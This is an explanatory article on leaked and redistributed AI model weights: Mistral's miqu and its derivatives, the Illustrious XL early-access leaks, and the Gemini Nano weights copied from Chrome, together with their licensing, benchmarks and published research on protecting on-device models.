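The 16-bit copy is about 140 gigabytes, nearly three times the size of the 5-bit file, so hardly anyone could run it on a home computer. People instead built new models from it and then quantized those. Hugging Face later listed 25 fine-tuned models, 50 merges, 13 add-on files and 14 quantized versions under 152334H's copy. The list includes only models whose uploaders named that copy as the parent.

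### Senku and Midnight Miqu

Early on, VentureBeat quoted Maxime Labonne as predicting that fine-tuned versions of miqu might beat GPT-4 "pretty soon". Two hobbyists made one of the earliest on 31 January, in a quick training run to test how well miqu could be fine-tuned, according to Featherless AI's *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024).

Senku-70B seemed to come closest to Labonne's prediction. A group called Shinoji Research trained it on SlimOrca, a public collection of instructions and model answers. The group reported a score of 84.89 on EQ-Bench, the test of emotional judgement on which miqu's 4-bit file had scored 83.5, and later raised this to 85.09. This is a small gain on a narrow test of 60 questions, which Paech (2023) had introduced only weeks before the leak.

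Other tests of Senku were less encouraging. In *MT-Bench Results*, leonardlin ran it on a test that scores two-turn conversations out of ten. Senku scored 7.99, level with GPT-3.5 at 7.94 and a full point below GPT-4. A model a tenth of Senku's size scored 7.96, so leonardlin advised against taking the results too seriously. One of Senku's makers suspected that they had trained it with a prompt format that conflicted with miqu's. In the discussion *Your benchs on 2 more models?*, another user tested Senku and a second fine-tune and found neither significantly better than the original miqu. The user also found that Senku had become "a bit drier and formal".

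Midnight Miqu, the most widely used descendant, was a merge by sophosympatheia, who had already made a fiction model called Midnight Rose. According to *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.0*, the first version combined Midnight Rose with 152334H's copy of miqu, keeping much of Midnight Rose's character while gaining miqu's ability to handle long texts. The two could be merged because both descend from Llama 2.

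In March 2024 sophosympatheia released version 1.5, which adds Tess-70B-v1.6, another fine-tune of miqu. The merging method, DARE, adds both models' task vectors (their differences from miqu's weights) to miqu. Before adding them, it can set a random share of the differences to zero and enlarge the rest to compensate. If it keeps half, a difference of 0.02 becomes either 0 or 0.04. Dropping some differences is meant to reduce how often the two models change the same weight in opposite directions.

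sophosympatheia found this combination by trial and error. In *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5*, sophosympatheia reports trying the same recipe with Senku in place of Tess, and a different merging method with Tess, and getting much worse results from both. The two versions of Midnight Miqu had almost the same EQ-Bench score. sophosympatheia preferred the newer one because it passed some private tests that the older one had failed, without writing any worse.

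The model was meant for "roleplaying and storytelling", and sophosympatheia had not tested it on anything else. Its page provides settings for SillyTavern, a program for conversations with fictional characters, and a long prompt that includes instructions for describing scenes and allows explicit content. The model was downloaded 5,399 times in the month before November 2024.

### Making a larger model by repeating layers

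Some hobbyists made miqu bigger without training it. A language model of this type passes a list of numbers for each token through its layers in order, and each layer adds a correction:

*x* → *x* + *f*(*x*).

The list of numbers passed between layers has the same length throughout the model, so the output of layer 20 can go back into layer 11. Layer stacking relies on this. A program copies overlapping slices of one or more models and joins them into a model with more layers, without averaging or changing any weights.

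A user called wolfram made several such models and published the recipes.

| Model | Layers copied, in order | Total layers | Weights |
|--|--|--|--|
| miqu-1-70b | 1–80 | 80 | 69 billion |
| miqu-1-103b | 1–40, 21–60, 41–80 | 120 | 103 billion |
| miqu-1-120b | 1–20, 11–30, 21–40 and so on to 61–80 | 140 | 120 billion |
| miquliz-120b | nine slices, taken alternately from miqu and lzlv | 137 | 118 billion |

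*miqu-1-120b* runs miqu's layers 1 to 10 once, then each of the next six blocks of ten layers twice in a row, and finally layers 71 to 80 once. All its weights come from miqu, but it needs 75% more computation per token than miqu does. wolfram's *miquliz-120b* instead combines miqu with lzlv, a Llama 2 descendant that hobbyists already liked.

Surprisingly, a model still works with extra layers, partly because neighbouring layers in a large model often make small, similar corrections. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed blocks of layers from several open-weight models and repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning. In some models, they could remove up to half the layers before scores on question-answering tests fell much. A model that can lose layers may also tolerate extra ones, though they may not improve it.

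The best evidence that repeating layers can help came later, from another model. In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) describes reaching first place on Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models in 2024 without training anything, by repeating one block of seven middle layers in Qwen2-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In a shorter post, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), Ng adds that repeating a single layer did nothing and repeating too many made the model worse. This is a reason to doubt that repeating 60 layers, as wolfram did in miqu-1-120b, improved miqu, but Ng used a different model and a different pattern of repeats.

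Users were more positive. One Reddit user called miqu-1-120b "slow as Christmas" but so good that they were thinking of cancelling their ChatGPT subscription. They praised how well it kept track of a long conversation, but complained that it kept apologising after an insult even when told to be a sarcastic assistant. The same user found miquliz-120b much less coherent, and wolfram soon replaced it with a second version. These comments are weak evidence that stacking itself improved the models, because wolfram chose to print them on the models' pages and the reviewer knew which model they were using.

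Few people could run models of this size. The full files of miqu-1-120b had 57 downloads in the month its page was archived, and two other stacked models on Hugging Face, Miqu-120B and MiquMaid-120B, had 8 and 22. These figures exclude downloads of quantized copies from other accounts.

### Who could give permission

Mistral never licensed miqu to the public. Meta's Llama 2 licence allowed Mistral to modify the model and use the result commercially, on conditions such as passing on Meta's terms to anyone who received a copy. It did not require Mistral to publish its version, and it gave outsiders no rights to what Mistral had added. Someone with a leaked copy could therefore at best claim Meta's permission to use the Llama 2 part.

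People who re-uploaded miqu attached their own licences. 152334H first released the converted copy under the MIT licence, which permits almost anything, then switched to a licence called NOMERGE. It changed "merge" to "NOT merge" in the MIT text and added a clause banning two popular merging programs by name. Hobbyists, including sophosympatheia and wolfram, ignored the ban and merged the copy openly, wolfram with one of the banned programs. Hugging Face lists 50 merges of the copy.

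They probably lost nothing by ignoring it. If copyright protects model weights, the rights in miqu belonged to Mistral and Meta, so 152334H could not license them. If it doesn't, there was no copyright to license. wolfram wrote on the models' pages that weights made by a machine "are not copyrightable" and that nobody could therefore restrict their use. wolfram stated this as fact, but the law was unsettled, and Anlatan had relied on the opposite view when it sent copyright notices over the NovelAI leak. Even without copyright, a company may have claims under contract or trade-secret law.

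Others were more careful. Senku's makers waived their rights only to their own changes and stated that the rest was a leaked model. sophosympatheia warned that models derived from miqu were all suitable only for personal use and that anyone who downloaded one accepted the legal risk, although "Mistral has been cool about it so far". On 7 February, a user reported 152334H's copy to Hugging Face as stolen, but closed the report the same day.

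Some companies have offered miqu and models built from it to paying customers. Featherless, a hosting company, lists 152334H's copy of miqu and, in *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* (2024), describes that merge as based on a leaked Mistral model. Puter offers Midnight Miqu through an API and acknowledges the leak. FriendliAI's *miquliz-120b-v2.0* advertises dedicated servers for one of wolfram's stacked models. Hosting companies often fill their catalogues automatically from Hugging Face, so a listing doesn't prove that anyone has paid to use the model. No company is publicly known to have built its own product on the leaked copy. The early-access customers for whom Mistral had trained the model may have built products on it, but they had permission.

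### Ten weeks ahead

When miqu leaked, many people considered Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B the best model available with open weights. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard gives the fairest comparison because it ran the same six tests on every model. Cohere Labs' *c4ai-command-r-plus* lists the leaderboard scores for Command R+ and several rivals. The Canadian company Cohere published Command R+, which has 104 billion weights, on 4 April 2024. The miqu score is for 152334H's copy.

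| Model | Available from | Average of six tests | Average without TruthfulQA |
|--|--|--|--|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 67.9 | 72.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | December 2023 | 72.7 | 74.3 |
| miqu | January 2024 (leak) | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| DBRX Instruct | March 2024 | 74.5 | 76.1 |
| Command R+ | April 2024 | 74.6 | 78.3 |

Miqu scored almost four points higher than Mixtral, a real advantage but not enough to make it a new class of model. It also appears to have stayed two points ahead of Command R+. That gap comes entirely from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Miqu scored 69.4 on it and Command R+ scored 56.3. Command R+ was very slightly better on the other five tests, which cover science, common sense, general knowledge and arithmetic.

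Command R+ also did well when people compared answers directly. Willison's *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena* reported on 9 April that the model had overtaken one version of GPT-4 and become the top open-weight model on the site, where users vote between two answers without knowing which models produced them. Ruder's *Command R+* called it the first model with publicly available weights to come close to GPT-4, though Ruder worked for Cohere. The licence for Command R+ ruled out commercial use, but miqu had no licence.

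Command R+ was less useful to someone with two 24-gigabyte gaming cards, because its files take up around 60 gigabytes at 4 to 5 bits per weight, compared with 41 for miqu's 4-bit version. Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral itself published in April, was less useful for the same reason, as it was even larger. People with two such cards had to wait for Llama 3 70B, which Meta released on 18 April and is almost exactly miqu's size.

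Hugging Face replaced its six tests in June 2024 because scores were bunching near the top, so the comparison with Llama 3 uses a harder set. *Challenging Human-Level Models* gives Llama 3 70B Instruct an average of 36.7, and miqu averages 28.8 on the same tests. These numbers look low partly because zero now represents random guessing, as Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains. On a test with four choices per question, a model that gets 35% right scores (35 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or about 13 out of 100. The eight-point gap is large on this scale, and Llama 3 was clearly the better model.

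Miqu's lead was therefore about ten weeks if Command R+ ended it, and nearly twelve for people who needed a model of the same size. Alibaba published Qwen1.5-72B, also about miqu's size, roughly a week after the leak, so the lead was much shorter if that model was as good as miqu. There is little evidence on which was better. david-infinimol reported that miiqu, a model made from miqu without further training, came eighth on EQ-Bench, ahead of both miqu and the chat version of Qwen1.5-72B, but this doesn't show which of those two ranked higher. Few hobbyists seem to have treated Qwen as a replacement, since most of the miqu models described here came out after it.

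### Why some people stayed with it

Llama 3 scored higher than miqu on tests, but it had drawbacks for people who wrote fiction. Meta had trained it on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, about a quarter of miqu's 32,000, so the early events of a long role-play would soon no longer fit in its context. A new base model also lacks the fine-tunes and merges that give an older one its style. People who liked Midnight Miqu had settings and prompts that worked, and a model that readily wrote explicit scenes.

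The tests measured little of what these users wanted. On Hugging Face's harder set, Midnight Miqu 1.5 averaged 25.2, below miqu. It scored higher than miqu on following precise instructions (61.2 against 51.8) but lower on difficult mathematics (2.4 against 10.8). Yet Midnight Miqu usually had thousands of downloads a month, while 152334H's copy of miqu had 354 in the only month for which a figure exists.

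By this measure, use had not faded by late 2025. In October, Hugging Face showed 8,940 monthly downloads for Midnight Miqu 1.5, up from eleven months earlier. Automated systems account for some downloads, and one person may download a model several times, so the increase doesn't prove that the model's audience had grown. But it suggests that a fair number of people still wanted a merge of a leaked model more than a year after open-weight models had overtaken it. The stacked models had only a few dozen downloads a month.

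### What Mistral has published since

Mistral has since published models far stronger than miqu. In July 2024 it released Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights. Willison called it a GPT-4-class model in *Mistral Large 2* and noted that its licence allowed only research and non-commercial use. Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under the much freer Apache 2.0 licence, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. People who built on it had full-precision weights and permission to use them, which miqu's users had lacked.

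When miqu leaked, Mistral sold its "Medium" line, whose answers miqu's resembled, only through its API. It later released the weights of Medium 3.5, on 28 April 2026 (Mistral, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning and code*, the licence allows commercial use but makes exceptions for companies with high revenue.

Mistral's newest large model, Mistral Large 4, has a trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors, and planned roughly three weeks of testing with developers, security experts and governments before publishing the weights, according to Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. The weights came out on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter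 Large 4 model*). Mistral describes it as the best open-weight model for coding and advertises its "clear lineage from inception to release", a claim it could not have made about a model retrained from Llama 2. At 4 bits per weight, Large 4 takes up about 500 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 21 gaming cards, so the hobbyists who ran miqu at home would need one of Mistral's smaller models.

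## Illustrious XL: early-access image models redistributed in 2024 and 2025

The Korean company OnomaAI makes the anime image model Illustrious XL and has published several versions for free. Users shared at least two of them before their free release. One of the company's developers says that test copies of v0.1 leaked, and in February 2025 a group calling itself Liberata put v1.0 on Hugging Face while OnomaAI was still charging for it. The developer warned that such leaks endangered the free releases, and users replied that a model described as open should not have been for sale.

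### The model and its versions

Illustrious has the same architecture as SDXL. OnomaAI started from Kohaku XL Beta 5, an anime version of SDXL, and trained it further on pictures and tags from Danbooru, the site that NovelAI had used for V1. *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes four versions.

| Version | Training pictures | Passes through them | Picture size | Free download |
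|--|--|--|--|--|
| v0.1 | 7.5 million | 20 | 1,024 × 1,024 | September 2024 |
| v1.0 | 10 million | 8 | 1,536 × 1,536 | March 2025 |
| v1.1 | 12 million | 4 | 1,536 × 1,536 | March 2025 |
| v2.0 | 20 million | 2 | 1,536 × 1,536 | April 2025 |

Illustrious XL v0.1 trained on 150 million examples, counting twenty passes through 7.5 million pictures. By the same count, Park and colleagues' figures for Animagine XL 3.1, an earlier free anime model, come to fewer than 9 million. Version 1.0 added another 80 million examples with 2.25 times as many pixels each, so this additional training probably took more computing than v0.1's.

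Developers often leave out some of a picture's tags at random during training, so that the model also works with short prompts. Park and colleagues found that this sometimes led to unrequested sexual images, presumably because the model had learned to connect such content with the harmless tags that remained. They therefore always kept the sexual tags, which users could then list in the negative prompt to exclude that material. Park and colleagues also kept artists' names, which NovelAI had apparently removed from V1's tags, and argued that hiding the names lets people copy a style without crediting anyone.

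### Ten days of early access

OnomaAI uploaded the v0.1 weights to Hugging Face on 20 September 2024, according to the history of its *Illustrious-xl-early-release-v0* (2024). Within two days, anyone who wanted the files had to share their contact details and accept the terms in the Illustrious team's *Model Card*. The terms set the official release for 30 September and "strictly prohibited" redistribution until then. Users could fine-tune and merge the model immediately but could not share the results until the official release date. The team reserved the right to withhold future versions if people broke the terms.

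Some testers evidently shared their copies anyway. In early 2025 AngelBottomless, in *Hello, this is author of Illustrious series*, wrote that "similar incidents" had disrupted the "v0.1 beta test" and "made us sleep forcibly for several months". The last phrase most likely means that the team paused its releases. AngelBottomless gave no dates and did not say who had shared the files or how far they had spread. If the copies came from the September early release, recipients had them at most ten days before everyone else. The lead would have been longer if they came from an earlier, closed test.

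OnomaAI seems to have kept to its planned release date. By 8 October another group had published a model built on v0.1 under the same licence, the Fair AI Public License, which requires people to publish any models they derive from a licensed one. In *Illustrious XL v0.1*, OnomaAI advised users to download only from official pages because of the risk of malicious files.

### Liberata's copy of v1.0

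OnomaAI trained v1.0 in July 2024, two months before it released v0.1, but did not offer v1.0 until early 2025, and charged for it. Users' comments are the only source for the terms of sale. Users named two hosting sites, Civitai and TensorArt, and one mentioned a price or limit of 10,000 buzz, Civitai's internal currency. AngelBottomless did not deny that people were paying, and wrote that training had cost a lot of money.

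Hugging Face's *Liberata Agora* shows that Liberata last updated its copy on 12 February 2025, so the model had leaked by then. The group reused OnomaAI's description of the model and its planned successors from *Illustrious XL v1.0*. It added a tag offering the model under the permissive MIT licence, although it had no rights in the model to grant. The user llama-anon reported the licence as wrong and argued that it should be AGPL, which requires people who distribute an altered version to share their changes.

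The *illustrious-xl-v1.0* page on Hugging Face has six such reports of legal problems, along with one user's complaint about the reports and another's thanks for the upload. The page was still up in April 2026. Hugging Face had acted quickly when Stability AI asked it to remove SDXL 0.9, but it isn't publicly known whether OnomaAI made a formal request. In a public message, AngelBottomless asked people not to do it again but did not ask Liberata to delete the files.

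Hobbyists who downloaded Liberata's copy of the leaked model could immediately use their existing v0.1 LoRAs with it, because OnomaAI had designed the versions to share add-ons. Park and colleagues show a LoRA trained on v0.1 working with v2.0, and OnomaAI advertised the same compatibility for v1.0. By contrast, hobbyists who moved to SDXL 0.9 had needed new LoRAs.

### Selling a model before opening it

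AngelBottomless wrote that OnomaAI had a "definite open source plan". The company wanted to introduce its models one at a time, giving people time to test each one and check that it worked with their tools, and then publish the weights. AngelBottomless promised official releases soon "unless similar situations are repeated". A company that sells early access can use the income to pay for training and still give the model away later. If a free copy appears in the first week, the company loses part of that income and may stop selling downloads or publishing models.

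Liberata replied politely that OnomaAI should treat the upload as a "valuable stress test" of its release strategy. Its message did not mention permission or the MIT licence.

One commenter made a better case against the company. Park and colleagues had called Illustrious an "Open Advanced Illustration Model" in the title of their report, and the commenter argued that charging for it, even temporarily, went against what people had been led to expect. Park and colleagues had promised to publish the series "sequentially", which allowed for delays, but they had not mentioned that people would have to pay for a version first. Other users pointed out that OnomaAI had trained on artists' work without permission or payment. This weakens the company's moral claim to be paid for the model, but it doesn't give Liberata a right to it.

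The same commenter cited miqu as proof that even larger companies can't keep their weights from spreading. The miqu leak did show that one customer's employee is enough. The risk also grows quickly with the number of people who have the file. If each of *n* buyers independently has a probability *p* of uploading it, the probability that at least one of them will is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.5%, the probability of a leak is about 5% for ten buyers and 92% for 500, so a company that sells downloads to the public should expect one. Leaks are much easier to avoid if the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and another user advised OnomaAI to do that, as NovelAI does. This user thought the company should admit it was a business, and also that nobody should use moral pressure to make others give their work away.

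The first commenter also predicted that supporters would pay for v1.0 even with a free copy in circulation. That may be true of some people, but neither side gave sales figures, so the thread doesn't show how much the leak cost OnomaAI.

### Did the leaks delay the free versions?

The v0.1 leak may have delayed v1.0. OnomaAI had the finished model by the summer of 2024 and warned in September that it might withhold later versions, so AngelBottomless's account of a pause of several months fits the dates. But OnomaAI may have needed that time to arrange sales and prepare hosting sites, and AngelBottomless had an interest in blaming the leak. There is no published schedule from before the leak to compare with the actual release.

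The v1.0 leak did not visibly delay OnomaAI's own releases. OnomaAI's *Illustrious XL 1.0* (2025), its listing on Civitai, gives 13 March as the publication date, and Hugging Face's *blue_pen5805* shows that the weights of v1.0 and v1.1 were on Hugging Face by about 21 March, roughly five weeks after Liberata's upload. Version 2.0 followed in April. The leak may have hastened v1.0's release, since OnomaAI had less to gain from charging for a file that people could get for free, but the company may have planned to open it in March all along.

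OnomaAI continued to sell early access. In *Illustrious XL*, its listing for v2.0 on a hosting site, the company announced that it would release each model in three stages, called "exclusive", "early access" and "open source". It also opened its own image-generation website, which offered some models unavailable elsewhere.

The longer-term record fits the developer's warning better. OnomaAI planned successors to v1.0, including a higher-resolution v3, but its Hugging Face activity log shows no new models between April and about December 2025. The leaks may have made the company more cautious, or it may have found that its own website earned more than downloads. A Hugging Face user had warned a year earlier that tolerating the miqu leak would discourage companies from publishing models. OnomaAI's case gives that argument some support, but most of that support comes from one developer's statement.

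OnomaAI released the official v1.0 under SDXL's licence, which allows commercial use, and according to SceneWorks' *illustrious-xl-v2-mlx*, v2.0's licence does too. From March, people could legally use v1.0 commercially without relying on Liberata's worthless MIT tag.

### What grew from the official release

The best-known descendant of Illustrious is NoobAI-XL, by the group Laxhar Lab. In *noobai XL 1.0*, the group names OnomaAI's official v0.1 repository as the model's parent, adopts the repository's licence and thanks the company for publishing "a powerful base model". Laxhar Lab trained NoobAI-XL on all of Danbooru up to about 23 October 2024 and on e621, a site for pictures of anthropomorphic animals. It also banned all commercial use, including the sale of generated pictures.

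The first public version of NoobAI-XL appeared on 8 October 2024, eight days after the official release of Illustrious XL v0.1. Laxhar Lab had trained it for five passes through the data on eight H100 chips. The September terms let anyone start fine-tuning early, so the group need not have used a leaked copy. Laxhar Lab's *NoobAI-XL (NAI-XL)* states that the group was "compelled to release an extremely premature version" against its wishes, but doesn't explain who or what compelled it. One of the group's testers may have leaked the model, or other users may have insisted that the licence required publication.

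Laxhar Lab found in its own test that NoobAI-XL drew more than 3,500 characters about 2% more accurately than Illustrious v0.1. At Christmas 2024, the lab released a new version, V-Pred 1.0. The settings in Laxhar Lab's *NoobAI XL V-Pred 1.0* show that the model uses both changes to noise handling that NovelAI had described for V3, so hobbyists got one of the main improvements in NovelAI's paid model without another leak.

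ChenkinNoob (2025), an independent team with advisers from Laxhar Lab, released a version of NoobAI-XL 1.1 on 25 December 2025, trained on Danbooru pictures from as late as November. The team thanked AngelBottomless for practical guidance, so at least one of Illustrious's developers was still helping people who built on the official release. In 2026 the team added 2.17 million game designs and other pictures for V0.5, with core data up to January of that year.

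Derivatives of the leaked copies are much harder to find. No well-known model has Liberata's upload listed as its parent. Some people probably trained on it in the five weeks before the official release, but if its weights are the same as OnomaAI's, nobody can tell from a finished model which copy its maker used. Someone with Liberata's file could check whether the two match by using the short hash on OnomaAI's Civitai page.

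The leaked v1.0 also had strong free competition. It could draw larger pictures than v0.1 and followed prompts in ordinary sentences better, but its training data ended in June 2024, four months before NoobAI-XL's. OnomaAI supplied it as a base model without tuning for attractive pictures, so many users would have preferred NoobAI-XL. Even the official v1.0 attracted little early work. OnomaAI's page for it at first listed 5 fine-tuned models and 6 merges, while v0.1 had 280 and 32 within about three months. Version 2.0 did better, and OnomaAI's page for *Illustrious XL v2.0-STABLE* listed 98 fine-tuned models and 208 merges by July 2026.

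Some hobbyists have since moved to Anima, a newer base derived from NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2 rather than SDXL. *OOO_ANIMA-29B-V10*, a model made from Anima, inherits a non-commercial licence from CircleStone Labs. A hobbyist made *Anima 2.9B* by expanding Anima from 28 layers to 40, copying neighbouring layers much as wolfram had done with miqu, and then training the new layers on anime pictures from as late as July 2026. People who switch to Anima have to replace their Illustrious and NoobAI-XL LoRAs, which do not fit its different architecture.

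## Gemini Nano: weights copied from the Chrome browser

Google's Gemini Nano is a language model small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Google ships it on Pixel phones and has included it in the Chrome browser since 2024. Chrome saves the weights as an ordinary file on the user's disk. In June 2024, users copied the file from a test version of Chrome and posted it on Hugging Face. A few people ran it without Chrome's interface or tried to convert it to common formats, but there is no sign that anyone built a serious model from it.

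### From a browser folder to Hugging Face

To get the model, a user installed Chrome Canary, the experimental version of the browser, switched on two hidden settings and waited for a download of just under 2 gigabytes. Willison (2024), in *Chrome Prompt Playground*, found the file in one of Canary's folders on a Mac. Copying it took no special skill. On 25 June, Browsertech Digest's *Trying out Chrome's Gemini API* (2024) mentioned an unofficial copy already online.

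The best-known copy, wave-on-discord's *gemini-nano*, has a 1.78-gigabyte weights file. The description of another, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, gives the file's location on Windows users' own disks, so some readers could get it without downloading this copy.

Google had described two sizes of Nano, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion weights, and Browsertech Digest could not tell which one Chrome contained. The size of the file fits both, because 1.8 billion weights at 8 bits each take up about as much space as 3.25 billion at a little over 4 bits. The tables inside the file settle the question. BoscoTheDog's thread *Oh man* includes conversion code that lists their dimensions. By those figures, one layer holds about 84.9 million weights and the vocabulary table another 524.6 million, so 32 layers would give

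32 × 84.9 million + 524.6 million ≈ 3.24 billion.

Hugging Face shows the same total for a converted copy, so the file is the larger version.

### Keeping weights secret on someone else's device

A model that runs on a laptop must be stored there. The developer can encrypt the file, but the app must decrypt the weights before the processor can use them, and the device's owner can inspect the app's memory. Phones restrict which files their owners can read, but *TZ-LLM* (2025) notes that people often bypass these limits by jailbreaking.

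Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, measured how well app makers protected their models. They collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. To detect encryption, they calculated the entropy of each model file,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value *i*. A byte can take 256 values, and *H* reaches its maximum of 8 when all of them are equally common. Encryption makes a file look random and pushes *H* close to 8, whereas unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues drew the line at 7.99. They found that 602 of the apps, or 41%, left their models unprotected, so anyone could take them from the installation package.

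To extract models from protected apps, Sun and colleagues ran the apps and searched their memory for the decrypted files. They report success with 66% of these apps. That figure presumably covers only the apps they tested this way, because they also report that the 18 different models they recovered appear in 347 apps, or 43% of all the protected ones. Some developers had encrypted their files several times, but the readable version still appeared in memory. The researchers deliberately used simple tools, so a more skilled attacker could probably have taken more.

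Someone who has the file may still be unable to reuse it. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI, concludes that custom encryption and unusual software make it much harder to recover a complete, working model. Chrome's copy of Nano was not encrypted, since a public Google library could load it directly, but its format caused trouble later.

Hardware can offer stronger protection. Many processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the device's owner can't normally look into. It is too small and slow for a whole language model, so several proposed systems disguise the weights and leave the heavy multiplication to the ordinary graphics processor. In a simple version, the sealed area multiplies each column of a table of weights *W* by a secret number and then shuffles the columns. The disguised table is

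*W*′ = *WDΠ*,

where *D* does the scaling and *Π* the shuffling. The graphics processor multiplies the layer's input *X* by this table and returns *XWDΠ*. The sealed area then reverses the shuffling and scaling to get *XW*, the correct result.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains a weakness of such schemes. Scaling a column does not change its direction, so doubling (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which points the same way. If the developer fine-tuned a public model, an attacker can undo the shuffling by matching each disguised column to the public column closest to it in direction. Zhou and colleagues extended this approach to other disguises and obtained copies that performed nearly as well as the protected models. They also propose a stronger disguise, but they have tested it only against their existing attack,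 not against one adapted to the new disguise.

### Whether it was a leak

The copying of Nano is a borderline case, better described as unlicensed redistribution than as a leak. Google let anyone with a suitable computer download the file through Canary, so the uploaders revealed little that was secret. But Google had not published the weights for general use or given anyone the right to republish them. Someone who got the file from Hugging Face therefore had a copy without Google's permission, even if they could have got one directly from Google.

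The upload did remove some of Google's control. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome checks a computer's hardware before downloading Nano, replaces the model when a new version comes out, and deletes it if disk space runs low. A copy from Hugging Face stays the same until its owner deletes it. Some developers would value that stability. In *Will Gemma 3n be built in Chrome?*, a discussion started by Jax (2025), Cuyler Stuwe complained that any unannounced change to the model could break an application built on it. A copied file would avoid this, but so would a fixed version of an open-weight model.

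The uploaders claimed no rights to the file. One disclaimed ownership and linked to Google's policy on prohibited uses. In the discussion *how to quantize to GGUF quantization*, a user doubted the model was real because Hugging Face's staff had supposedly said they would delete a real one within 30 minutes. wave-on-discord's copy was still up about five months after it was uploaded. It isn't publicly known whether Google asked Hugging Face to remove it.

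### Running and converting the copies

The easiest way to run the copied file was MediaPipe, Google's free library for running models in apps and web pages. With two short files of web code and a small local server, a user could prompt the model from a web page. BoscoTheDog linked to a Reddit post about running it in the Brave browser. In *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, wave-on-discord at first warned that the file was a base model and wouldn't be very coherent, then noticed that Google had given it some training to follow instructions.

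People who wanted to train or merge the model had to convert it first. The user ethanc8 wrote a script that ran for more than two hours and then ran out of memory while saving. Another user, QuietImpostor, completed a conversion in about 7 hours and 20 minutes on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to *Gemini Nano Safetensors*. But a bug had flattened the tables of weights into single lists. QuietImpostor fixed it in the autumn of 2024 with help from OpenAI's o1-preview, which also cut most of the conversion to a minute or less. QuietImpostor's *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2* contains the corrected weights.

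Even a correct conversion provided only the weights, and running them also requires code for the model's architecture, which Google had not published. In *Gemini-Nano-Gemmafied*, QuietImpostor tried to get round this by relabelling the weights as a model from Gemma, Google's open-weight family, so that existing programs would load them. It is unclear whether the result gave sensible answers. Two models can have weight tables of the same shape but use them in different calculations, in which case one model's weights produce nonsense when run with the other's code.

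Hugging Face lists two fine-tuned models under wave-on-discord's copy, but it can also apply that label to a simple conversion. Google did fine-tune Nano. Google's *Enhancing Gemini Nano* (2025) describes a LoRA that improved Nano's summaries, and Chrome now downloads similar add-ons for tasks such as proofreading. In 2024, users found an "adapter" alongside the weights and couldn't work out its purpose. It was probably an early add-on of this kind.

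The copies also seem to have drawn little interest on Hugging Face. wave-on-discord's copy had 102 likes by November 2024, and oongaboongahacker's *Gemini-Nano* had 19 by March 2025. QuietImpostor's corrected conversion and Gemma version had one like each. Hugging Face did not track downloads of wave-on-discord's file, but it showed 15 a month for QuietImpostor's first conversion and 5 for *Gemini Nano from Chrome Canary 128.0.6557.0*, a version for PyTorch. Midnight Miqu, the merge of a leaked Mistral model, had over 5,000 downloads in a month in late 2024, although it is more than twenty times as large and much harder to run.

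### Why so few people wanted it

The best explanation is that people already had good alternatives. Google had been publishing small Gemma models since February 2024, with documentation, code and permission to fine-tune them. Android Authority's *Here's how to enable Gemini Nano in Chrome for offline, instant chats* (2024) also reports running Meta's larger Llama 3 at about 50 tokens per second on the mid-range PC used to test Gemini Nano. There is little evidence comparing the copied model with the Gemma models of that summer, so it may have been somewhat better. But only a clear advantage would have justified the extra work, and early users did not report one. Android Authority's tester got good short answers, but requests for essays failed, possibly because of a bug in the web page used for the test. Browsertech Digest found the model decent at simple programming, but its replies often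 broke off early.

The awkward format slowed people down. Hobbyists had a usable 16-bit copy of miqu within two days of its leak, whereas a corrected conversion of Nano took months. Miqu was easier because it shared Llama 2's architecture, for which everyone had the code. When someone suggested writing the missing code for Nano, another user replied that it would be "very very very hard". The difficulty explains why some enthusiasts gave up, but if many people had wanted the model, more than a handful would probably have worked on it.

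Nano's small size alone explains less. It limited what the model could do, but Android Authority considered Nano's ability to run on a wide range of computers its main attraction. Hobbyists do work on small models when they are open. For example, one user adapted Google's openly licensed Gemma 4 E2B to run in a browser and published it as *Gemma 4 E2B-it WebGPU W4*. Nano's size mattered mainly because many people who could run it could also run something larger and better. The copy also didn't save anyone money, since Chrome's version was free, while people who used NovelAI's leaked model avoided a subscription.

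### Converging with an open model

The file in Chrome has grown since 2024. By November of that year, another user, dejanseo, had posted a later 3.17-gigabyte version as *gemini_nano_v2 / weights.bin*. In May 2026, *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, a technical account of Chrome 148, listed a 4.27-gigabyte file for computers with a suitable graphics processor and a 2.86-gigabyte file for others. Many users first noticed the model that spring, when Chrome downloaded the file without a clear explanation. Google later told Kerns (2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*) that the installed models take up about 4 gigabytes, although Chrome requires about 20 gigabytes of free space before downloading them.

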